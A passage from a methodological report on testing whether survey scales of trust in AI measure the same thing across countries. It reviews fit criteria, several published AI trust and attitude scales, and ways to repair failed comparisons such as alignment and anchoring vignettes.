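Zero is perfect, and values below about 0.06 count as good. For the French data with equal loadings, this gives the square root of 67.46 / (12 × 12,981), or 0.021. (If chi-square is smaller than df, analysts count the difference as zero.)

Analysts then check how much these measures worsen from one step to the next. The most popular limits come from Chen, who ran two sets of simulations for *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007). With more than 300 people per group, a fall in CFI of more than 0.01, together with a rise in RMSEA of more than 0.015, indicates that loadings or intercepts are unequal. In the French data, CFI fell by 0.003 when the loadings became equal and by another 0.007 for the intercepts, so van de Vijver and colleagues accepted both. (They give Chen's limit for RMSEA as 0.03,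 which is a mistake worth watching for in other papers too.)

Chen's limits come from comparisons of two groups. A seven-item scale in 47 countries has to satisfy 276 equalities among loadings and another 276 among intercepts, and small deviations add up. Rutkowski and Svetina simulated 10 and 20 groups and proposed different limits, which Sokolov (2019), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, summarises:

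| Limits from | Groups | Loadings: largest fall in CFI | Loadings: largest rise in RMSEA | Intercepts or thresholds: largest rise in RMSEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, 2007 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rutkowski and Svetina, 2014 | 10 or 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rutkowski and Svetina, 2017, for ordered categories | 10 or 20 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The 2014 limits are looser for loadings but not for intercepts, so they don't justify accepting a large rise in RMSEA at the scalar step.

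Sokolov ran simulations with 10, 30 and 50 groups, using four items with four possible answers each. CFI generally distinguished fully equal loadings and thresholds from very unequal ones, but sometimes failed to detect small inequalities. Those may hardly distort the averages, so missing them isn't too worrying. RMSEA did worse. It was typically above 0.05 at the metric and scalar steps when two items shared something besides the construct, even though everything was equal across groups. In a trust survey, two items about accuracy with nearly the same wording could have this effect, and an analyst might attribute the high RMSEA to a difference between countries. Sokolov suggests revised limits but warns readers to use them with great caution.

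CFI and RMSEA can also give conflicting results. *Comparing self-regulation strategies among adult learners* reports a test with 1,711 people in Poland, Serbia, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. At the scalar step, CFI fell by 0.063, six times Chen's limit, while RMSEA rose by only 0.009, which is within the limit. This can happen because RMSEA divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom, and each new equality constraint adds degrees of freedom. Under a strict reading of Chen's rule, which rejects invariance only if both changes exceed their limits, the scale would pass. The researchers concluded that only metric invariance held, which seems right given the large fall in CFI.

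This freedom to choose the criterion probably affects what gets published. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed published tests and found that studies reporting measures such as CFI also reported higher levels of invariance. That may be only because chi-square is too strict in large samples. In *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, Hayduk (2016) argues that researchers seldom test the configural model properly before they constrain parameters to be equal. If the model is wrong in every country, equal loadings don't mean much. Few models would pass a test of perfect fit with 48,340 people, but a study that reports only changes in fit, and never how well the configural model fitted, deserves this criticism.

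### What a scalar failure does to a ranking

A scale that fails the scalar test may still rank countries roughly correctly. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions about whether scientists are trustworthy. The twelve items passed the metric test but failed the scalar test. They then recalculated the scores with alignment, a method that allows for some differences in loadings and intercepts, and got usable results for only two of the scale's four parts.

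After this, 62 of the 68 places changed rank, typically by three positions. But nearly all of that movement came from dropping half the items. When Yang and Ma compared adjusted and unadjusted scores for the same six items, 36 places changed rank. The typical place moved by one position or none, although one moved by eleven. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one, so these figures show how much the ranking depends on the method, not how wrong the unadjusted ranking was.

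Researchers disagree about what to conclude from failures like this. According to Yang and Ma, some think the problem is overstated and that comparisons can be valid without strict equality. Others reply that unequal measurement can distort averages, rankings and correlations in ways that are hard to tell from real differences. Both could be right, depending on how a ranking is used. Moderate inequalities in measurement may not matter if the chatbot company only wants to know whether a country is near the top or the bottom, but if it plans to treat 26th place differently from 46th, a single bad item could be responsible for that gap.

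### Treating answers as ordered categories

The basic factor model treats the answers 1 to 7 as equally spaced. But respondents see labels such as "somewhat willing", and the step from "neither" to "somewhat willing" may be larger than the next one.

The alternative is to assume that each person has an exact but unobserved degree of willingness, and that thresholds divide the range of willingness into the available answers. With four answers there are three thresholds. A person whose willingness is below the lowest threshold chooses the lowest answer, a person between the lowest and the middle threshold chooses the next one, and so on. Scalar invariance then requires equal thresholds across countries rather than equal intercepts.

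This model can detect problems that a single intercept would miss. Breustedt points out that translation may change how people judge the difference between "a great deal of trust" and "quite a lot of trust", which would shift the threshold between those two answers but not the others. If people in Japan tend to avoid strong answers, as their Melbourne/KPMG results might suggest, the thresholds on either side of the midpoint will be further apart there.

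Whether to treat answers as continuous matters most when there are few possible answers. Breustedt, whose questions had four possible answers, cites simulations in which treating such answers as continuous made countries appear to have different structures when they had the same one. Van de Vijver and colleagues note that analysts of large samples commonly treat answers on agree–disagree scales as continuous. This is more defensible for the seven-point Melbourne/KPMG items than for the four-point statements about AI doctors and teachers in the 35-country study.

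Treating answers as ordered also makes the levels of invariance harder to test separately, because the chance of giving a particular answer depends on the loading and the thresholds together. Breustedt and some others therefore test only configural and full invariance, while Sokolov keeps all three levels. If very few people in some country choose an answer, an analyst may merge it with a neighbouring one. *The Effects of Collapsing Ordered Categorical Variables on Tests of Measurement Invariance* warns that this makes the scale less reliable and can improve the fit artificially.

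### Choosing the reference item

Trust has no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose one. She can assume that trust varies by the same amount within every country and use that spread as the unit. Or she can set the loading of one reference item to 1 everywhere, which assumes that the item works equally well in all the countries. Breustedt found no evidence to justify either assumption for political trust, but thought it easier to argue that a particular item works equally well everywhere.

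When all the loadings and intercepts have to be equal across countries, the choice of reference item doesn't affect how well the model fits. It matters once the test has failed and the analyst wants to know which item caused the failure. Suppose that in the "make use of" example she picks the mistranslated item as the reference, and so assumes that its intercept is the same in both countries. Its average is 1.2 points higher in B, so she concludes that trust is 1.2 units higher there. The other two items have the same averages in both countries, so she concludes that their intercepts in B are 2.8 instead of 4.0. Her conclusion that there is a gap in trust and two faulty items fits the answers as well as the correct one, that there is no gap and one faulty item.

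To choose between them, she needs some other reason, such as a translator's opinion or the assumption that most items work properly. Breustedt used confidence in parliament as a reference item because it was the item most closely related to the construct in 22 of 32 countries when each was analysed separately, then checked that other choices gave similar results. That check is good practice, but a close relationship is a weaker reason for choosing an item, because an item can have a high loading in every country and still have intercepts that differ between countries.

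### Using MICOM instead of a factor model

Some researchers don't treat trust as a hidden cause of the answers. They define it as a composite, a weighted sum of the items, and let software choose the weights. To test such a score they use a procedure called MICOM, short for "measurement invariance of composite models". *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) describes its three steps:

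1. Check that the items, the treatment of the data and the software settings are the same in both countries.
2. Check that the weights from the two countries produce nearly the same scores.
3. Check whether the composites have equal averages and variances.

To compare the weights, the analyst calculates everyone's score twice, once with each country's weights, and correlates the two sets of scores. If the weights are equivalent, the correlation is close to 1. To set a cutoff, she randomly reassigns people to the two countries, perhaps 1,000 times, and recalculates the correlation each time. If the real correlation falls among the lowest 5% of the shuffled ones, the composite differs between the countries.

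If two countries pass the first two steps, they have what MICOM calls partial invariance, and the analyst can compare how trust relates to other things. If they pass all three, she has full invariance and can also pool the data. (In factor analysis, "partial invariance" means something else, namely that some items have equal loadings or intercepts and others don't.)

None of MICOM's steps tests the intercepts, which is a serious gap for ranking countries. The survey with the "make use of" item would pass the first two steps, since adding 1.2 to everyone's answer doesn't change how the items move together. In the third step, the analyst would find that the averages differ, but she wouldn't know whether people in B trust AI more or were asked an easier question.

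MICOM is also awkward to use with many countries because it compares them in pairs. Five countries make 10 pairs, but 47 make 1,081, and about 54 of those would fail a 5% test by chance even if the weights were equivalent everywhere. With small samples, a pair may instead pass only because the test is too weak to detect a difference. That could have happened in the five-country study, which had between 107 and 133 people in each country.

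### Why reliability and back-translation are not enough

A high Cronbach's alpha in every country and a careful translation are worth having, but neither establishes scalar invariance. Survey reports often use them to support comparisons between countries.

In the "make use of" example, if trust and each item's error have a variance of 1, alpha is 0.75 in both countries despite the bad item, because adding a constant to an item's scores doesn't change alpha. Alpha is better at revealing weak loadings. In the example where two items have loadings of 0.25 in country B, alpha drops to 0.32 there, low enough that an analyst would notice.

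Translating a questionnaire back into the original language, as the Melbourne/KPMG team did, catches outright errors but can miss subtler ones. If "rely on" has been translated with a phrase that means "make use of", the person translating it back may well write "rely on" because the questionnaire is about trust, and the error goes unnoticed. Words with the same dictionary meaning can also differ in force, so that people in one country say "completely willing" more readily than people in another. Even correctly translated words can refer to different things in different countries, as with the civil service. A question about AI in hospitals may call to mind a tested diagnostic system in one country and a chatbot on a nurse's phone in another.

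Comparing scores from international student surveys requires thorough translation and standard procedures, but it also assumes that people everywhere understand the construct in the same way (Buchholz and Hartig, 2019, *Comparing attitudes across groups*). Van de Vijver and colleagues report that scales often fail invariance tests despite the great effort that went into developing them. The five-country MICOM study used back-translation and removed two items to make the scale reliable, but only three of the ten pairs of countries then passed the test of equal weights. That test would not have detected a shifted intercept.

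## What the tests have found for AI trust scales

Researchers have tested at least two scales of trust in AI across countries, one in China and the United States and the other in five smaller samples from countries including Brazil and Mongolia. Neither scale performed well enough to justify ranking the countries by their unadjusted average scores. Other tests have covered scales of attitudes to AI or of confidence in learning to use it. These scales measure different constructs with different items and translations, so a confidence scale could work equally well in 12 countries where a trust scale fails.

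### Scales of trust

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed the Human-AI Trust Scale for systems such as ChatGPT. They began with 72 items, gave them to 1,546 people in China and the United States, and kept 22. They then tried the shorter version on 700 people in China and 726 in the United States. Its items form four groups:

- affective trust, such as "AI is my close friend"
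- competence trust, such as "I can trust the information presented to me by AI"
- benevolence and integrity, such as whether the AI would keep a secret
- perceived risk, such as "The AI is deceptive"

The company with the medical chatbot would mostly care about competence trust, because a patient can accept a wrong dose from a chatbot without thinking of it as a friend.

A model with these four factors fitted the combined answers well (CFI = 0.956, RMSEA = 0.055). When Sun and colleagues compared the two countries, configural and metric invariance held, but scalar invariance held only in part, because they had to let the intercepts of some items differ. (They report the fit numbers for each level in a supplement.) Researchers can therefore use the scale to compare how trust relates to, say, frequency of use in the two countries, and can compare average trust if their model allows for the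 differing intercepts. But a higher raw average in one country doesn't by itself show that people there trust AI more.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the scale "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups". This is right for gender but too strong for the two countries. They also sorted people into six profiles by their scores on the four groups of items, and reported that Americans were less likely than Chinese people to be in the largest profile, which combines high trust with low perceived risk. But if some intercepts differ between the countries, an American and a Chinese person with the same level of trust could end up in different profiles.

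That comparison is doubtful for two more reasons. The paper interprets odds ratios of 0.49 for one profile and 5.11 for another as both meaning that Americans were less likely to belong to the profile, when one of them should mean the opposite. The Chinese participants were also ten years younger on average and more often women (68% against 52%), so even a perfect scale would not have isolated the effect of nationality.

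The Human–Computer Trust Scale did worse. It is the scale from the five-country study that used MICOM, which compares item weights but can't detect a shifted intercept. The 586 participants in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia came from the researchers' own networks and local institutions. They watched a two-minute video about facial recognition in China and London, then answered questions about having such a system in their own country. The researchers chose facial recognition because they expected few people to have experience with it, so the answers would reflect a general disposition.

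Some items gave trouble before the comparison of countries even began. One item about competence was weak in Singapore and Estonia, and one about risk was weak in Malaysia and Mongolia. In Malaysia the risk items had a composite reliability of 0.23, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. After dropping both items, the researchers found equal weights in three pairs of countries: Singapore and Brazil, Singapore and Estonia, and Mongolia and Malaysia. In the other seven pairs, between one and three constructs failed, most often trust itself. (The discussion in *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* has this backwards at one point, with three pairs failing instead of passing.)

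These results can't all be right. If the weights are the same in Singapore and Brazil, and also in Singapore and Estonia, they must be the same in Brazil and Estonia, but that pair failed the test. Probably at least one pair passed only because the samples were small. No pair had equal average scores. The researchers took this to suggest that people in different countries perceive trust in technology differently, but averages would also differ if everyone understood the questions the same way and some countries trusted facial recognition more.

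Invariance tests across gender are easier to pass, and developers of new scales often report them. For example, *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* presents eight items on how trustworthy people find large language models and reports invariance across gender. That result is useful for comparing men with women, but it doesn't establish invariance across countries, because men and women in one country usually read the same translation. The Human-AI Trust Scale illustrates this limit.

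### Scales of attitude and confidence

*Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale* (Talik, Talik and Grassini, 2025) tested a four-item scale, AIAS-4, on 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. None of its items is about trust. Someone may well think that AI will improve her work and still refuse to give it access to her bank account.

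When Talik and colleagues made the loadings equal across the three countries, CFI fell by only 0.003, but RMSEA rose by 0.031, about twice Chen's limit. They attributed this to the item about whether AI is good for humanity, let its loading differ, and accepted partial metric invariance. At the scalar step, CFI fell by 0.025 and RMSEA rose by 0.060, both well beyond the limits. They advise against comparing average attitudes between the countries and suggest leaving the humanity item out of cross-country research.

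The evidence against that item is weak. RMSEA started at zero, so almost any misfit would have produced a large rise, and 0.031 is still a good value. The average answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, point to a different item:

| Item | Poland | UK | US | US minus Poland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 | 0.45 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 | 0.55 |
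| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 | 1.31 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 0.51 |

Americans scored about half a point higher than Poles on three of the four items, including the one about humanity, but 1.31 points higher on the one about future use. If the two groups differed only in attitude, these gaps should be similar, given similar loadings. So an American seems to agree more readily that she will use AI than a Pole with the same attitude. This may not reflect a difference between the two nations, because the Americans came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, while a Polish research company interviewed the Poles. Dropping the humanity item would widen the overall gap between the countries from 0.71 to 0.77 points, while dropping the future-use item would narrow it to 0.50.

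The scalar test also seems to contain a mistake. It should make the intercepts equal but let average attitudes differ between countries, since researchers want to measure that difference. With three countries and four items, such a model has 15 degrees of freedom, or 13 if the loading of the humanity item can differ. Talik and colleagues report 17, which matches a model that also forces the average attitudes to be equal. Part of the misfit may therefore come from a real difference in attitude. The uneven gaps in the table suggest that the intercepts differ anyway, but a corrected test would be worth running.

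The best result for any of these scales comes from Oksanen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*. They measured self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can succeed at a task, which here was learning to use AI. The cross-country test used answers from 13,796 people in 12 countries. Seven are European (Finland, Poland, Germany, France, Italy, Portugal and Ireland), and the others are the United States, Brazil, South Africa, Japan and Australia:

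| Level | CFI | RMSEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | 0.989 | 0.109 |
| Metric | 0.988 | 0.087 |
| Scalar | 0.979 | 0.097 |
| Strict | 0.958 | 0.116 |

The scale narrowly reached scalar invariance. At that step CFI fell by 0.009, within the limit of 0.01, and RMSEA rose by 0.010, exactly the limit that Rutkowski and Svetina proposed for many groups. But the configural RMSEA of 0.109 is poor, above even the relaxed cutoff of 0.10 that Oksanen and colleagues adopted. Hayduk complained that researchers hurry past the configural model when they get results like this. The poor fit may have a harmless cause, however. In the countries with the worst fit, RMSEA became acceptable once the model allowed the first two items to share something besides self-efficacy, and Sokolov's simulations showed that such a pair can raise RMSEA even when a scale works identically everywhere.

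The wording of the items is a more serious worry, because all five begin with "I'm confident in my ability to". If the Japanese word for "confident" sounds more boastful than the English one, Japanese answers to all five items will be lower, and the test won't detect this. Japan did have the lowest average, 19.3 on a scale from 5 to 35, while Brazil had the highest, 28.7. The test supports comparing these averages as far as any such test can, but a bilingual reader should check the translations before anyone relies heavily on the gap.

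Oksanen and colleagues were unusual in testing across countries. They cite a 2024 review by Lintner of 16 AI literacy scales, none of which had been tested for cross-cultural validity.

### One question about trust in 12 countries

The same project also measured trust in AI in these 12 countries. In *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 11,259 people who used at least one smart or AI-driven technology every day. Respondents rated their trust in AI in general, in companies that develop AI, and in social media giants, with one question for each on a scale from 1 to 7.

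So nobody can run the usual invariance test on these trust answers, even though the sample is large and the research team overlaps with the one that tested the self-efficacy scale. The self-efficacy scale passed, but that doesn't show that the trust answers can be compared across countries, and the two measures rank countries differently. Among these AI users, the Japanese had the lowest self-efficacy of the 12 countries but the third-highest trust in AI, after Brazil and South Africa.

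Japan's place is also surprising because it averaged 3.81, well above France (3.19) and Germany (3.14), while all three countries averaged 3.5 in the Melbourne/KPMG survey, which also used a seven-point scale. The difference may be partly because Cvetkovic and colleagues included only daily users. Japanese respondents may also have chosen the midpoint, 4, more often, as their answers varied less than those of any other country. Since most countries averaged below 4, choosing it often would push Japan up this ranking, although it would lower Japan's percentage of "willing" people in the Melbourne/KPMG survey.

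Comparisons within a country are safer. In all 12 countries, people trusted social media companies less than AI in general. A person who tends to give high answers will give them to both questions, so the habit largely cancels out when we subtract one from the other. (The companies themselves were harder to keep apart, since Google was an example in both questions about companies.)

Cvetkovic and colleagues also compared what predicts trust in each country. They measured positive attitudes to AI with four items from the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS). The standardised coefficient for these attitudes was 0.41 in Finland and 0.21 in Poland. The gap may mean that attitudes matter more for trust in Finland, or that the four items measure attitude less well in Polish. The researchers report high reliability for the items, which makes the second explanation less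 likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Trust and distrust

All of this assumes that trust in AI is one quantity, so that low trust means high distrust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, using the most common questionnaire on trust in AI, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure trust in automated systems. It has seven positive items, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five negative ones. Many researchers reverse the answers to the negative items, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and average all twelve items into a single trust score.

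Scharowski and colleagues registered their plan in advance, recruited 1,500 people in the United States and kept 1,485 responses after quality checks. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the questionnaire after each. The system worked properly in one video and failed in the other, where either the chatbot gave false answers (such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000) or the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

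A one-factor model fitted badly (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157). A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better (CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103), but its RMSEA was still far above the usual standard of 0.06. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found a correlation of about −0.95.

Even −0.70 probably overstates how strongly trust and distrust are related, because it combines people who saw a good system with people who saw a bad one, and the bad system's failures both lowered trust and raised distrust. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the correlation among people who watched the same video was only about −0.46. Many of them must have scored fairly high on both or fairly low on both.

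But the wording of the items might explain this. All the trust items are positive and all the distrust items are negative, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read score high on both, which makes trust and distrust look more independent than they are. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, but think older theories justify the distinction by treating distrust as involving fear and suspicion, not merely a lack of confidence. In their data, pleasant feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), and unpleasant feelings correlated more strongly with distrust. However, the questionnaire about feelings also consists of positive and negative words, so a habit of agreeing with negative ones could produce a similar pattern.

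Other studies have found the same split between trust and distrust, but it could again come from item wording. In the Human-AI Trust Scale, perceived risk forms its own factor in both China and the United States, but it is also the only factor with negative items. Sun and colleagues put 3.7% of people in a profile with high trust and high perceived risk. In Poland, Talik and colleagues found that AIAS-4, whose items are all positive, correlated at 0.83 with the positive half of GAAIS but only 0.48 with the negative half. A questionnaire that included negative items about trust, such as "I can't depend on the AI", could help to identify the cause. The split would be about trust and distrust if those items grouped with the positive trust items, and about wording if they grouped with the distrust items.

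If trust and distrust are separate, a single score can hide large differences. Here are two invented countries that fill in the twelve-item questionnaire:

| | Trust (7 items) | Distrust (5 items) | Single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| Country B | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.67 |

In one hypothetical country, A, few people have used a chatbot, and people have no strong views about it. In another, B, many people use one daily and have seen it write good letters and invent legal cases. A trust ranking would put the two countries side by side. The chatbot company would want to tell them apart, because people in B may already check its answers, while people in A may not know that they should. Scharowski and colleagues suggest testing whether distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does, which would show whether this guess is right.

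They advise researchers always to report trust and distrust separately. This is sensible for a study in one country, but it makes comparisons between countries more vulnerable to differences in how people answer. If people in one country answer every item a point higher out of politeness, their trust and distrust scores both rise by a full point. The single score rises by only 0.17, because the reversed items cancel most of the effect. Researchers comparing countries should therefore look at both the separate scores and the single one, and be wary of any difference that appears in only one of them.

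The Melbourne/KPMG trust scale has no reversed items, so it avoids the problem they cause. But a low score is ambiguous in the same way, since a person who is unwilling to trust AI may be suspicious of it or just unfamiliar with it.

### Which comparisons the tests support

The cross-country results are as follows:

| Scale | Construct | People | Level reached | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
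| Human-AI Trust Scale | Trust | China 700, US 726 | Metric, with some equal intercepts | CFI 0.956 and RMSEA 0.055 for both countries combined |
| Human–Computer Trust Scale | Trust | Brazil 133, Singapore 109, Malaysia 107, Estonia 117, Mongolia 120 | Equal weights in 3 of 10 pairs | MICOM gives no CFI or RMSEA for the comparison |
| AIAS-4 | Attitude | Poland 511, UK 230, US 300 | Metric for three of four items | CFI 1.000 and RMSEA 0.007 at that level, 0.975 and 0.067 at the scalar level |
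| Learning self-efficacy | Confidence | 13,796 in 12 countries | Scalar | CFI 0.979 and RMSEA 0.097 |
| Single questions about trust | Trust | 11,259 in 12 countries | Cannot be tested | None |

These results support comparing average trust in AI only between China and the United States, and only with a model that corrects for the shifted items. They support comparing how trust relates to other variables for that pair and, more tentatively, for the three pairs that passed MICOM. Confidence in learning to use AI is the only measure whose plain averages can be compared across many countries.

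The two tested trust scales cover seven countries between them. The Melbourne/KPMG survey ranks 47 countries, while Ipsos covers 32, Edelman 28 and Pew 25. Spain isn't one of the seven. Malaysia is, but it could be compared only with Mongolia, on a scale about facial recognition. The company therefore has no tested scale for comparing its two markets, Spain and Malaysia.

The 68-country reanalysis of trust in scientists shows that larger tests are feasible. The Melbourne/KPMG team could run one on the survey answers it already has.

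## What to do when the test fails

A failed scalar test doesn't show why people with equal trust answer an item differently, and the right response depends on the cause. If a translator chose a bad phrase, the analyst should correct for it. But if people in one country rate AI as inaccurate because chatbots handle their language badly, their low rating may be accurate, and correcting for it would remove a real difference.

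### Finding the cause

Six causes are plausible in a survey of trust in AI:

| Cause | Trace in the answers | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The translation made an item milder or stronger | One item is too high or too low for everyone who read that version | Give bilingual people one version or the other at random |
| People picture different things as "AI" | Items that go together in one country don't in another | Cognitive interviews |
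| People use different AI systems | The gap shrinks among users of the same system | Ask which systems they use |
| A habit of agreeing | People agree with opposite statements | Balanced items |
| A habit of choosing extremes | Many 1s and 7s, even on unrelated questions | Count them on questions that have nothing to do with AI |
| A wish to look good | Answers change when an interviewer is listening | Assign people at random to an interviewer or a private form |

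In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to answer a question and then explain the answer. After the item about relying on AI output, she might ask, "What kind of system did you have in mind?" If people in one country describe factory robots and people in another describe ChatGPT, the item needs rewriting. If both describe ChatGPT, but one group has seen it make more mistakes, the item can stay as it is, because the difference in their answers is real.

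Agreeing and choosing extremes are response styles, habits of answering that don't depend on the question's content. Balanced items, half of them worded for trust and half against it, can separate the habit of agreeing from trust. Suppose a Malaysian averages 6 on the positive items and 4 on the negative ones, while a Spaniard averages 5 and 3. Half the difference between the two averages measures trust, and it is 1 point for both people. The midpoint between the two averages should be 4 for someone without the habit. It is 5 for the Malaysian, who adds a point to everything. With only positive items, she would have seemed more trusting than the Spaniard by a full point. (This assumes that distrust is just the opposite of trust. If they are separate attitudes, she may have strong feelings in both directions.)

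People who tend to choose extreme answers give scores further from the midpoint. If everyone in two countries answers 1.5 times as far from a midpoint of 4, averages of 4.6 and 3.4 become 4.9 and 3.1, and the gap grows from 1.2 points to 1.8. If this happens in only one country, that country's average moves up or down depending on which side of the midpoint it started.

Social desirability, the wish to give answers others will approve of, is harder to detect because people may give the approved answer even on a private form. One solution is a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four plus "I would follow medical advice from a chatbot", so they don't have to admit directly that they would. If the average counts are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people would follow the advice.

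These last three causes can shift all the items together. Invariance tests don't detect such a shift, and repairs that adjust only the items that stand out can't correct it.

### Freeing a few intercepts

The simplest fix is partial invariance, which lets the faulty item's intercept differ between countries while keeping the other intercepts equal. In the invented "make use of" survey, countries A and B had equal trust, but the mistranslated item about relying on AI output made B score 0.4 points higher. If the analyst gives that item its own intercept in B, the estimated gap in trust falls to zero.

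*Approximate Measurement Invariance*, by Lek, Oberski and colleagues, describes partial invariance as treating small differences between countries as exactly zero and leaving large ones completely free. This works if the analyst frees the right items. Software usually suggests freeing the intercepts that would improve the fit most, but in a survey with seven items and 47 countries, about 14 of the 276 equalities among intercepts would fail a 5% test even if all of them held. A careful analyst therefore chooses the items to free using half of the sample and checks them in the other half.

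Robitzsch and Lüdtke, psychometricians who doubt that comparisons require invariance at all, also point out that if an analyst frees different items in different countries, the comparison of Poland with Germany may depend on different questions from the comparison of Poland with Austria. Freeing an item can also remove the information someone most needs. In the invented survey, the item that no longer counts measures willingness to rely on AI output, which is what the company with the medical chatbot cares about most.

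### Alignment and approximate invariance

With dozens of countries, choosing intercepts by hand is impractical. Asparouhov and Muthén proposed alignment in 2014 to automate the work. The analyst first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts in each country. A computer then searches for the country averages and spreads that minimize the total penalty for differences in loadings and intercepts. The penalty grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so one large difference adds less to the total than several medium ones.

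The table shows how this works for the "make use of" survey, where B is 1.2 points higher on the first item and equal on the other two. The last column uses the square of each difference instead.

| Assumed gap in trust | Differences left in the intercepts | Square-root penalty | Squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2, 0, 0 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.16 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 | 0, 1.2, 1.2 | 2.19 | 2.88 |

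The square-root penalty is smallest when the gap is 0, which is correct. The squared penalty is smallest at 0.4, the same gap the analyst would get by averaging the items. So alignment can give quite different results depending on which penalty the software is set to use.

Alignment assumes that most items work properly. If the translator had made two of the three items 1.2 points easier, the square-root penalty would be smallest at a gap of 1.2, and the only good item would look faulty.

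Approximate Bayesian invariance makes the opposite assumption, that every intercept differs a little between countries and the differences roughly cancel out. The analyst specifies beforehand how large the differences are likely to be, for example that 95% of them lie within 0.2 points of zero. This has much the same effect as a squared penalty, so in the "make use of" survey it would give a gap of about 0.4. It is the better choice when many small errors affect all the items, but not when a single item is badly wrong.

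With seven items, the answers can't reliably show which assumption is right. Robitzsch and Lüdtke conclude that there is no statistical reason to prefer one method in general. An analyst who has interviewed respondents and found one bad translation has a non-statistical reason to prefer one.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes can correct for a response habit that affects every item. King and colleagues introduced them in a 2004 paper on comparing survey answers across cultures. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same response options to rate people in short fictional stories, the vignettes. Everyone reads the same stories, so differences in these ratings should reflect how people use the scale. In one of the paper's examples, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico, but the order reversed once the researchers compared each person's answer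 with their own vignette ratings.

A vignette for AI might read: "Ana has a rash. She asks a chatbot what it is, buys the cream it suggests and doesn't ask anyone else." Respondents rate Ana's willingness to rely on AI and their own. If a Malaysian gives both Ana and herself a 6, and a Spaniard gives both Ana and himself a 4, each has rated themselves as willing as Ana, so the two-point gap between them comes from how they use the scale.

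The method needs two assumptions:

- People apply the same standard to Ana as to themselves. This fails if someone exaggerates her own trust to look modern but has no reason to exaggerate Ana's.
- People everywhere see the same amount of trust in the story. This fails if buying a cream without asking a doctor seems reckless in Spain but ordinary in a country where the nearest doctor is hours away.

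Vignettes also lengthen the questionnaire, and respondents sometimes rank the characters in an order that makes no sense. Still, adding a few vignettes to the next international survey would probably improve its ranking of countries more than adding another thousand respondents per country.

### Comparing profiles instead of levels

If no correction makes the countries' averages comparable, researchers can still compare how trust differs between uses of AI within each country. Suppose people in country A rate their trust in healthcare AI at 5 and in hiring AI at 4, while people in country B rate them at 6 and 5. Even if B's answers are all one point too high, people in both countries trust healthcare AI one point more than hiring AI.

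Comparing uses within a country fails if the shift affects only one of the questions. A habit of choosing extreme answers also makes the differences within a country look larger, so the order of the uses is safer to compare than the size of the gaps. The company could learn which of its products Spaniards are most willing to rely on, but not whether Spaniards are more willing than Malaysians to rely on them.

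### A full case: trust in scientists

Yang and Ma tried these repairs when they reanalysed the 68-country survey of trust in scientists. The scale has three items each on scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. When they made the intercepts equal across countries, CFI fell by 0.029, nearly three times the usual limit. When they kept only the 24 countries where the model fitted best, CFI still fell by 0.020, which is also above the limit.

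The researchers next tried partial invariance, but the software couldn't find a solution. They then used alignment separately for each of the four parts, and accepted a result only if fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differed noticeably between countries and R² exceeded 0.90. R² here measures how well differences in the construct itself explain the differences between countries' loadings and intercepts.

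All four parts met the first condition. Of 816 loadings, 9 differed, three of them for competence in Albania, and of 816 intercepts, 78 differed, or just under 10%. But competence and integrity had enormous negative R² values, a sign that the calculation had broken down, so Yang and Ma dropped both. Integrity failed in all six versions of the analysis. Competence failed only in the version that included all 68 countries and used survey weights, which count people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Albania's data may be part of the reason, because the weighted model fitted very poorly there (CFI = 0.591).

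The top and bottom of the ranking survived. Nine of the top ten countries and eight of the bottom ten kept their places in those groups. Some countries in between moved a long way:

| Country | Original rank | Rank after alignment | Rank after alignment, without weights in the averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 22 | 20 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 38 | 26 | 24 |
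| Uruguay | 41 | 56 | 38 |
| South Korea | 50 | 61 | 63 |
| Ethiopia | 64 | 66 | 37 |

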